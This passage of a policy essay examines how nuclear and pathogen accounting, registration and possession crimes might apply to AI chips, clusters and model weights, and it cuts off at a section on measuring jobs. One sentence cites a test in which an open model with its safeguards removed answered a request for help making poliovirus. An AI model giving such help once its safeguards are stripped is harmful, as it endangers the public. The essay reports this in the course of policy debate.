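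The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, uses a *significant quantity* to judge whether such a gap matters. This is roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some arms control specialists think a skilled designer needs much less, but physics sets a minimum, and the agency has used the same figures for decades.

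The IAEA aims to detect the loss of unirradiated plutonium within about a month, because a thief could quickly turn it into a weapon, but allows up to a year for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel.

Nuclear material accounting works less well at larger plants. A factory that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add cameras and seals. The Energy Department's 1996 history of American plutonium listed about 2.8 of 111 tonnes, or 350 significant quantities, as "inventory differences". Hardly anyone believes this plutonium was stolen, but the accounts alone can't rule out theft.

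Chips avoid the measurement problem because they are separate objects with serial numbers. This makes them easier to count than plutonium solution, and far easier than the bacterial cultures whose inventories the National Research Council called unreliable.

### The same sum for chips

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second might average 40 percent of that speed during a training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, it completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so reaching the 10^26 threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

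If the world had 5 million of these chips and the accounts were 99 percent accurate, 50,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough to finish the run in 58 days. Accounts accurate enough to satisfy most auditors could still miss enough chips to train a frontier model in secret.

Five million is also too low. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. It estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and expects the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with the less precise 8-bit numbers that major developers now widely use for training.

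| Stock of H100-equivalents | 1 percent missing | Days to 10^26 at 16 bits | Days to 10^26 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50,000 | 58 | 29 |
| 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | 200,000 | 14 | 7 |
| 60 million (projection for end of 2026) | 600,000 | 5 | 2 |

The same calculation in reverse gives a significant quantity for chips, which is about 32,000 H100-equivalents for a 90-day run at 16-bit precision. That is one chip in every 620 sold by the end of 2025, and perhaps one in 1,900 by the end of 2026. At 8-bit precision, the run needs half as many chips. A law that counted chips would therefore have to specify the precision, unlike a law that counts plutonium by the kilogram.

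Nobody currently keeps accounts this good. Epoch AI works from earnings reports and press coverage, its ranges typically span a factor of two, and it does not track scrapped chips. It guesses that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and that most of the other 4 to 8 million had yet to be installed. That gap is legitimate, but it is more than a hundred times the significant quantity. A compulsory register would be much more accurate than an outside estimate, but it would need prompt records of shipments, installation and disposal. If owners scrapped 2 percent of 20 million chips in a year without reporting it, 400,000 would be unaccounted for even though none had been diverted.

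Counting the chips already in circulation would also be a problem. A regulator would have to begin by asking private holders to declare their chips, as the health department did with pathogens in 2002.

The sum leaves out a physical constraint. Missing chips are useful for a frontier run only if someone brings them together, connects them with fast cables and supplies them with at least 60 megawatts. Ten thieves who each took a few hundred chips would have ten small clusters. Techniques for training one model across many sites would weaken this constraint, and Belfield lists progress in them among the developments that would undermine the case for governing compute.

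### A quantity that shrinks

Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which depends on physics, the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. Researchers have estimated that developers of language models can reach the same abilities each year with roughly a third of the computation they needed the year before. Epoch AI also estimates that raw speed per chip grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

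| Years from now | H100s needed for a 90-day run | New chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 6,700 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 290 |

The table tracks a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today. On these assumptions, 290 of the latest chips could train such a model in three years' time. By then, a register designed to detect 32,000 missing chips would be too coarse, and one designed to detect 290 would have to cover tens of thousands of small owners.

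Whether this defeats accounting depends on what the regulator fears. If certain abilities, such as skill at designing pathogens, are always dangerous, the significant quantity keeps falling and accounting fails within a few years. But a regulator may care mainly about the most capable models of the day, and the computation used to train those has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. A thief with 32,000 chips would already have been behind the frontier, and the number of chips needed to match it is rising.

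The same distinction applies to chips sold before a register exists. If the total stock triples every year, those chips will make up a ninth of it after two years and will matter little at the frontier. But 20 million undeclared H100-equivalents would still be enough for hundreds of training runs at 10^26 operations.

### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers need an export license, and evading the rules is a crime. These rules are the closest thing to a real trial of chip controls, and smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

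Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and news reports, left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of illicit dealers in China by how much each one sold. The two estimates overlap, which is reassuring, but the first depends heavily on a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that the public learns of about a quarter of all smuggling.

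One of the cases looks like an accounting problem. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025, according to press reports. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Under the formula, about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, and because most of them are newer than the H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 26 days. No one has proved that these chips went to China, and some may have been in storage or in transit, but material accounting would require someone to explain the gap.

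The other large case is an indictment of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company had far too little capacity to store or use what it was buying. If it had needed a registered site, as buyers of pathogens do, the order would have looked suspicious from the start. But the alleged culprits worked for the supplier, so the government would have had to do the check.

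Smugglers also sell in small lots. Reporters found dealers in China offering dozens of chips a month, and others filling orders for 200 or 300. These sales add up, but each is far below any sensible significant quantity. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so an American register could stop chips from being smuggled into the country but not from being resold there.

### Can a chip report where it is?

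Belfield proposes registering every advanced chip under a unique identity, then recording each change of owner and conducting random audits. A later step would build location checks into the chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check for advanced chips that American companies export. Later that year, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers see roughly where their chips are.

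The usual method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the signal cannot have traveled more than 1,200 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server and is not in China. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem nearer. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, since the network may be slow.

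The method has two obvious weaknesses. An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can leave a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in its place, and a chip that never connects to the internet can't respond at all. The second is less serious, because a registry can treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. Nuclear inspectors treat broken seals in much the same way, as a sign of where to investigate but not as proof of theft.

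Location checks would have been most useful in cases like Megaspeed's, but they do nothing about renting. Epoch AI notes that current export rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries over the internet. A chip can therefore be where its registration says and still be used by someone the rules were supposed to exclude.

### The company, the site, the chip or the run?

In nuclear law, the holder of the material is usually also its user, but AI chips are often owned by one company and used by another. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its owner and Anthropic's competitor, xAI. A register of chip owners would list xAI but not Anthropic.

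Registering each training run would identify the right party, but officials would have to define a run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation used to generate artificial training data counts, and how to treat a run that crashes and restarts or a model that keeps learning after release. They also ask whether a small model is covered if its developer trains it using a better method that a large model discovered. Different states could give different answers, and companies would have a reason to design their runs to stay just under the registration threshold.

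A count of training operations can also miss important models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which in 2024 outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also improve when given more computing time per question, which a training total does not include. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts compute as a way to choose which models to examine but also wants tests of dangerous abilities.

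*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes registering models instead. Developers would enter each frontier model in a government database before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The proposal cites the select agent database and the NRC's registry of radioactive devices as precedents but does not include licensing. Its best idea, which is closer to the pathogen rules, is to require businesses that use a frontier model to check that it is registered, so developers who ignored the system would lose customers.

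Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing, and the rules would apply to all of the company's work. This would cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or leaks a training method. They note that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. Few companies would be covered, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

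Their argument is persuasive for oversight of well-known developers but much weaker for the people possession laws are meant to catch. Someone who trains a dangerous model on diverted chips has no reason to report a research budget, and a spending threshold doesn't cover a newcomer who needs a thousand chips instead of 32,000. This is why the nuclear and pathogen laws apply to every person.

### New York's register

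New York registers companies rather than chips or data centers. Its RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027, and the state opened its online portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding registration by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

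The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* is worded like a licensing statute. Under it, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, which the developer must renew every two years and when the model changes hands. But the developer only has to file the statement and pay its share, presumably of the office's costs, and no official has to approve anything. This is registration in the ordinary sense, unlike registration under the select agent program.

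The revenue test is the law's weak point. A new company could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above the threshold and sell nothing. Like all frontier developers, it would have to publish information about its models and report serious incidents, but it would not have to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would include it.

The register does not cover chips or data centers, but the statute lets the office decide what a disclosure statement contains, so the office could probably ask where a developer trains its models and whose hardware it uses. The answers would link the tenant to the site with little extra effort. New York is still building the capacity to use such information. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment in September, and EconoTimes'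 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that in November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law.

A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would go further by requiring independent audits, and it could limit the computing resources companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). By contrast, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models, which De Mooy discusses, sets up voluntary security reviews before release and explicitly disclaims mandatory licensing.

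### Checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could report who uses the chips they rent out. They already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that costs more than $170 million, so any provider would notice such a customer.

The rule could copy the pathogen law's ban on supplying unregistered customers. A cloud company would have to verify the identity and registration of any customer who rented, for example, a tenth of the computation needed for a frontier run. The 2024 Senate bill required identity checks only on foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January of that year. Limiting the checks to foreigners makes little sense under a licensing system, because unlicensed American developers would be breaking the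 law too.

A customer could split a job among several providers or rent through shell companies. Splitting a single run is awkward because the parts must exchange data constantly, but the small experiments leading up to it are easy to spread among providers. An agency that received reports from every large provider could combine them, which no single provider can do.

### At what size is it worth it?

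A practical threshold for registering a site is the ability to complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year. On the assumptions above, that takes about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The chips alone would cost about $270 million, and the site would use around 16 megawatts. Registration would be a small burden for a data center of this size, since even ten times CDC's highest estimate of the first-year cost of joining the select agent program would be less than 3 percent of the cost of the chips.

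The number of registrants would be manageable too. If all the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in sites of exactly 8,000 each, there would be 2,500 sites worldwide. The true number is much lower because the largest sites are far bigger, such as Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 700,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records suggest that 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States, so an American register would cover most of it.

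Below that size, registration does not seem worth the cost today. A university with 500 chips would need almost 16 years to reach 10^26 operations, and the fixed costs of compliance might lead it to give up the work, as some pathogen laboratories did. For small owners, it would be enough for manufacturers to record each sale and dealers to report large or unusual orders, which would cost the owners almost nothing.

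Several parts of nuclear registration would therefore carry over well: a named holder, an approved site, a record of every transfer and a responsible official. Reconciling the register with a physical count is worth attempting at large sites, where a missing rack of servers is easy to notice and owners already track their equipment for insurance. But regulators should not treat a match between the two as evidence that nobody has trained a frontier model, because the chips most likely to be misused are those that were rented, smuggled or bought before the register began.

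The registration threshold could not stay at 8,000 H100s for long. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a site with 300 H100s will be able to do in three years what takes 8,000 now. Those 300 chips cost about $10 million, which many universities and mid-sized companies could afford. Lowering the threshold to that level would give the agency thousands of registrants, few of them a threat, but keeping it at 8,000 would mean missing more of the sites that could do harm each year.

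## Could possessing chips or model weights without a license be a crime?

A register of data centers needs a penalty for owners who stay off it. The penalty in the nuclear and pathogen laws is prison, and Congress could fairly extend that to the owner of a large unlicensed cluster of AI chips, but not to someone who owns a few chips. For model weights, the answer depends mostly on whether the developer has already published them.

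### What makes a possession offense fair

A possession offense punishes people who have not hurt anyone, so Congress has to choose its target carefully. Holders must be able to tell whether they have the forbidden item, as a laboratory can by testing a sample for plague bacteria or measuring its share of uranium-235. Few people should have the item for innocent reasons. The select agent rules cover ricin but not the beans of the castor plant, which grows in ordinary gardens. The danger should be obvious enough that an ordinary person would expect a law about it. Anyone who learns of the law should also have an easy way to obey it. In 2002, for example, people with unregistered pathogens could destroy them.

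Two U.S. Supreme Court cases address when an item's danger alone should alert its holder that it may be regulated. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped sulfuric acid without describing it as a corrosive liquid on the shipping papers. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the company knew it was shipping acid but not that it knew the labeling rule, because anyone who handles dangerous materials should expect regulation. It added that pencils and dental floss might be different. Three dissenters worried about people who ship such a package once in a lifetime, but agreed that juries would readily infer knowledge in people whose business it is to know the rule. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the machine gun case the Court later relied on in *Bryan*, police had found that Staples's rifle had parts that let it fire automatically,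 though he said it had never done so for him. He faced up to ten years in prison. The Court required proof that he knew what the rifle could do, because Americans have long owned guns lawfully and even a dangerous object can be too common to alert its owner to regulation, though a hand grenade would. The Court also doubted that Congress would want to imprison a driver who didn't know his car's emissions had drifted over the legal limit.

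Both cases interpret statutes, so Congress could write a harsher law if it made its intent clear. But a crime that requires courts to disregard innocent ignorance is a bad model for a technology that most people do not understand.

### Chips and clusters

AI chips are easy to define by speed and to count by serial number, but they are otherwise a poor fit for a crime of unlicensed possession. Probably fewer than half of them do frontier work, and an owner would have no reason to suspect from the chip itself that having it might be a crime. A ban on unlicensed possession could make criminals of a biology department with a secondhand server or a bank that repossessed a failed start-up's computers.

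A cluster of 8,000 H100-equivalents, the registration threshold suggested earlier, however, costs so much and uses so much power that nobody owns one unknowingly. The owner has engineers, lawyers and an electricity contract. But servers don't look dangerous, so a company could still argue that nothing had alerted it to the law. Congress could address this by requiring chip sellers to give every large buyer written notice of the licensing rule, much as nuclear suppliers must post the criminal provision that applies to their staff.

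The harder problem is deciding which chips to count together. Two data halls on one campus with a fast link between them are clearly one cluster. A company with 5,000 chips in Ohio and 5,000 in Texas may not be able to train a single model on all of them today, but could perhaps do so in a few years. A workable rule would add up the speed, at a stated numerical precision, of all the chips that one company and its affiliates have linked closely enough to train one model. Owners could calculate this total from their own records.

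Owners could comply easily. During a grace period they could register, sell some chips or split the cluster.

The case for making unlicensed possession a crime weakens if the licensing threshold falls. By the earlier arithmetic, it might need to fall to 300 chips within three years. It would then cover many universities and mid-sized companies, some of which would cross it by accident when they upgraded. Prison is hard to justify at that level, and civil fines would be a better penalty for failing to register.

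### Weights

An agency could identify a file of model weights exactly by recording its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. But changing one number among a trillion changes the fingerprint, so the law would also have to cover retrained and compressed versions, just as the select agent rules cover a weakened strain once someone restores its virulence.

Defining weights by what the model can do would be worse for the holder. Staples's rifle looked like any other rifle, and a weights file reveals even less. Even the developer may not know what the model can do. A list of named models would be fairer, but an agency might not be able to update it fast enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the usual steps for a major federal rule. The White House can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can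 then review the final version for another 90. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule. The paper recommends that Congress exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

Making it a crime to possess unpublished weights of a listed frontier model without a license would pass the fairness test. The lawful holders would be the developer and perhaps a cloud company, and almost anyone else with a copy would have stolen it or got it from someone who did.

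Published weights fail the test because they have many lawful holders. A letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Meta and IBM, and the number roughly doubled within a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. OpenAI and Google, which sell access to models whose weights they keep secret, were among those that signed later. Anthropic also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

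The Commerce Department wrote an export rule on model weights that exempted published ones because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. It began rescinding the rule in May 2025.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning any model, open or closed, that fails a government safety assessment. MacCarthy cites a test by the nonprofit CivAI in which an open model, with its safeguards removed, answered a request for help making poliovirus to start a pandemic. Opponents say weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy replies that users would need a hosting site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company, and American law can reach both. Governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse images, although some people still have them.

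The comparison with illegal images is useful because U.S. federal law already makes it a felony to knowingly possess such a file, with a defense for someone who had fewer than three and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. But these images are recognizable on sight and have no legitimate commercial use, and neither is true of a weights file. MacCarthy's reply works better against hosting companies than against individuals, who can pass a file on by hand and run smaller models on their own machines.

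So a law on weights could reasonably make it a crime to publish a listed model, or to hold a copy of one that its developer never released. Making it a crime to keep a model that was lawfully downloaded last year would be much harder to defend.

### How weights compare with pathogens

Model weights resemble bacteria more than uranium because a theft can leave the owner's inventory looking right. A thief needs only a trace of a culture, and can copy a file without removing the original. The National Research Council's remedy for bacteria, recording access instead of counting vials, would also suit weights.

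Most of the differences between pathogens and model weights make weights harder to control. Growing a pathogen takes skill and equipment, the culture can die or mutate, and it may infect the person growing it. A copied file is identical to the original and needs no care. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send that to another country in about 13 minutes, without anyone carrying it across the border.

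Running the model is the main obstacle for a thief. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the full terabyte of weights takes 13 of them, which would cost about $440,000 at the 2022 price. Most individuals could not afford to buy them, but renting them at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $33 an hour, and compressed versions of the model need fewer chips. Weights are also safer than a contagious pathogen in one respect, since an escaped germ can infect people who never went near the laboratory.

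Published model weights cannot be recalled. Governments could gather the remaining official stocks of smallpox into two laboratories after vaccination ended its spread, but they could not do the same with anthrax, which lives in soil around the world. The select agent rules exempt anthrax in soil until someone collects or cultivates it. Published weights are more like anthrax in soil, except that anyone can collect them with a single download. A law that copied the pathogen rule exactly would therefore make each unlicensed download a crime.

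### Are weights speech?

If weights count as speech under the First Amendment, courts would review a law licensing them much more strictly. The main precedents come from encryption software. In the 1990s the government treated encryption programs as munitions and required a license to export them. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote one called Snuffle, sued because the rules kept him from publishing or teaching it. A district court held that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech, and the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 1999. According to a Lawfare contributor, the appeals court stressed that people also read and analyze source code. The ruling did not cover *object code*, the translated version that a computer executes. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision, so the ruling is not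 binding precedent.

Two other appeals courts held that source code can be speech, but they gave the government more room to regulate it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court said that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court held that code can be speech even if its main purpose is practical. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* uses that holding to defend chatbots. The court still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

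In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues on free speech grounds that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company exercises editorial control, as a newspaper does, when it chooses training data and sets a model's guardrails. Another contributor to Lawfare goes further and treats language models as a form of pure speech because they are models of human expression. On that view, the government could regulate them only through a narrow rule that serves a compelling interest. A possession crime would face a further problem because the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, though it later allowed an exception for child sexual abuse images.

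The usual argument against treating weights as speech is that they perform a function and express nothing. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive although its elevator shafts are not. Engineers write training algorithms, teach them and argue about them, so those are probably speech. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine, as object code does. Mark and Scher overstate the precedent when they say Bernstein's case denied protection to object code, because the court left that question open.

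A 2026 decision gives the reply better support. New Jersey had made it a crime to give people without a gun manufacturer's license the files that program a 3D printer to make a gun, and Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that purely functional code, with no actual or intended expressive use, falls outside the First Amendment. The company had not said enough about its files to show that they were more than functional. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, written by gun control lawyers, adds that the burden is on whoever claims protection for code.

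New Jersey's law is structured much like a license for weights, since it restricts a computer file to licensed recipients. But the court's test depends on how people use the file. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better claim to protection as speech than a company that publishes the same weights for customers to run. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, since it confirms that some code is speech. In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

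A license requirement could survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights are speech. Mark and Scher write that courts accept some licensing of speech if the law has clear standards, decisions come quickly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. The Center for AI Policy's draft looks weak on clear standards because judges would have scored an applicant's reputation. Mark and Scher also point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching conflict resolution to terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. They think courts would accept a similar argument about AI and biological weapons more easily than one about losing control of AI. They advise legislators to write the law on the assumption that the First Amendment applies.

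### Secrets about the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act already controls information as well as material. Its category of Restricted Data can include a private citizen's idea from the moment they have it, a doctrine known as "born secret".

The government tested its power to restrict nuclear weapons information in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article revealed essential features of the design that were not in the public literature. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, blocked publication with an order he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

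Warren conceded that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would seriously damage free speech, which a later court could correct, while nobody could undo the deaths if he allowed publication and it contributed to a nuclear war.

The order did not keep the secret. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. After another newspaper printed a letter from a private citizen that disclosed the secret itself, the government dropped the case. An appeals court canceled the order, and the magazine ran the article that November.

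Warren's reasoning would apply more strongly to a truly dangerous model than it did to Morland's article, because a country that read the article still had to build an industry to make a bomb, while a person who downloads weights has the finished product. But the government would have weaker evidence of the danger. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known in 1979, and no AI system has caused destruction on anything like that scale. Weights would probably also be harder to contain, since the bomb secret got out within months even though people had to copy it on paper.

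Secrecy also makes prosecution harder. Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence could reveal more secrets. In a trial over stolen weights, prosecutors might likewise have to explain to a jury what the model can help someone do.

### When a treaty's words are too broad

If a law against possessing AI systems copied a treaty's broad wording, it could run into the same trouble as the U.S. chemical weapons law did in the Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. She went to her rival's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on surfaces including a doorknob. The only injury was a minor burn on the thumb. A judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison for possessing and using a chemical weapon.

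The statute followed the Chemical Weapons Convention and defined a chemical weapon as almost any toxic chemical that a person has for a non-peaceful purpose. On the government's reading, a parent who decided to poison the family goldfish with vinegar would have possessed a chemical weapon. The Court rejected that reading because no ordinary speaker would call Bond's conduct chemical warfare, and because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over local assault cases from the states. The Court noted that most of the few earlier prosecutions had involved terrorist plots or substances that could kill many people, and it left those undisturbed.

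An AI company would probably get less help from this decision than Bond did. Training a frontier model is not a local crime of the kind states have traditionally handled, so only the Court's argument from ordinary meaning would apply. That argument might protect a student whose chatbot happened to meet a treaty's sweeping definition of a dangerous system. But the student would have to wait for a court to rule, and Justice Antonin Scalia thought the chemical weapons law plainly covered Bond.

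A definition can also fail by being too narrow, as in *United States v. Gibbs*, where a list left out ricin because it depended on an outdated cross-reference. A treaty-based AI crime would be safer if it used a numerical threshold or an agency's list, rather than relying on an exception for peaceful purposes to protect people the law isn't meant to reach.

### Four cases

If Congress copied the nuclear and pathogen crimes and only replaced reactors with large clusters, and uranium or select agents with listed weights, these would be the closest charges in four situations.

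| Situation | Nuclear rule | Pathogen rule |
|---|---|---|
| A firm runs a large cluster without registering | Possessing a facility without a license; willful; up to 10 years | Unregistered possession; knowing; up to 5 years |
| A cloud provider rents to an unregistered customer | Unlicensed transfer or use; willful; up to 10 years | Transfer to an unregistered person; knowledge or reasonable cause to believe; up to 5 years |
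| An employee copies weights home | Possessing material without a license; willful; up to 10 years | Unregistered possession; knowing; up to 5 years |
| A licensed laboratory exceeds its permitted run | Operating outside the license, up to 10 years, or breaking a rule, up to 2; both willful | No crime while the registration lasts; civil penalty of up to $500,000 |

Suppose a company buys 20,000 H100s through several subsidiaries and tells nobody. On the earlier assumptions, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Prosecutors would have an easier case under the pathogen rule, because they would need to show only that the managers knew what they had. Under the nuclear rule, they would also need to show that the managers knew the conduct was unlawful, though hiding the purchases behind subsidiaries would help prove this, as using stand-in buyers did in *Bryan*.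 Only the nuclear rule covers attempts, so only it could apply before the chips arrive. Neither rule covers a company that keeps several separate clusters just under the threshold, and the pathogen rule also doesn't cover one that rents chips instead of buying them.

Neither law fits cloud computing well, because the chips never leave the provider's building and nobody transfers anything. The nuclear rule on facilities would cover the customer, since it bans unlicensed use as well as possession. The pathogen rule would suit the provider better if Congress replaced "transfer" with "give access to". A provider that sold an unregistered customer $170 million worth of computing would find it hard to deny that it had reasonable cause to ask questions. Under the nuclear standard, it could say that it hadn't known the sale was illegal. A customer might still evade these rules by dividing the work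 among five providers, each of which would see only an ordinary account, or by renting from a foreign company beyond the reach of US law.

An engineer who is authorized to use model weights at work might copy them to a drive to experiment at home over the weekend. A rule modeled on the pathogen rule would cover this because a registration applies to one site, so the engineer's clearance would be no defense at home. The offense would also cover conduct that is hard to prosecute under existing law. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which a prosecutor might struggle to prove against a person who only wanted to tinker.

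If the government classified the weights, prosecutors could also use the law against unauthorized retention of national defense information. Mark and Scher recount that Jack Teixeira, who shared military secrets in an online chat group, pleaded guilty to both keeping such information and passing it on. But if an engineer copied the weights, the employer would still have its own copy and might never notice the theft. A possession law would also need to protect an engineer whose laptop had backed up the file automatically, perhaps with a defense for anyone who promptly deletes the copy and reports it.

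Suppose a developer is licensed for a run of 10^26 operations but continues to 3 × 10^26. Only the nuclear rule would make this a crime, because it requires license holders to follow the terms of their license. Under the pathogen rule, the developer would risk a $500,000 fine, while the extra computing would cost about $345 million to rent. The threat of losing its registration would be a much stronger deterrent, because the developer could then no longer lawfully keep its other models.

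A prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer knew it had passed the limit. A run that slightly exceeded the limit after a crash and restart would resemble the car with bad emissions, but developers keep detailed logs, and few could plausibly claim to have miscounted by a factor of three. Neither rule would cover a laboratory that stayed within its permitted 10^26 operations but used a better training method to produce a more capable model than the agency had approved.

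## Could inspectors enforce a compute license?

A prosecutor who charged a developer with conducting a larger training run than its license allowed would need to prove the run's size, and most of the evidence would be inside a data center. An inspector with access could use ordinary methods to count the chips and find out who was using them. Measuring how much compute a single job used is harder, and showing that the job was a training run is harder still, because researchers have tried some of the necessary methods only on small models and others not at all.

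### Counting chips

An inspector would check the serial numbers in a random sample of racks against the register. Recent Nvidia data center chips also hold a secret key that proves their identity, so inspectors could check many more chips over the site's own network.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, suggests using cameras to detect whether anyone removes or tampers with chips between inspections. Data centers normally have cameras already. Inspectors could also compare the finished building with its design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

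Someone independent of the manufacturer should count the chips, because a manufacturer that has already been paid has little reason to look hard for missing ones. Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, came up again at congressional hearings in December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped there. Huang said he had not known that chips were going to China through the company.

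### Measuring a job

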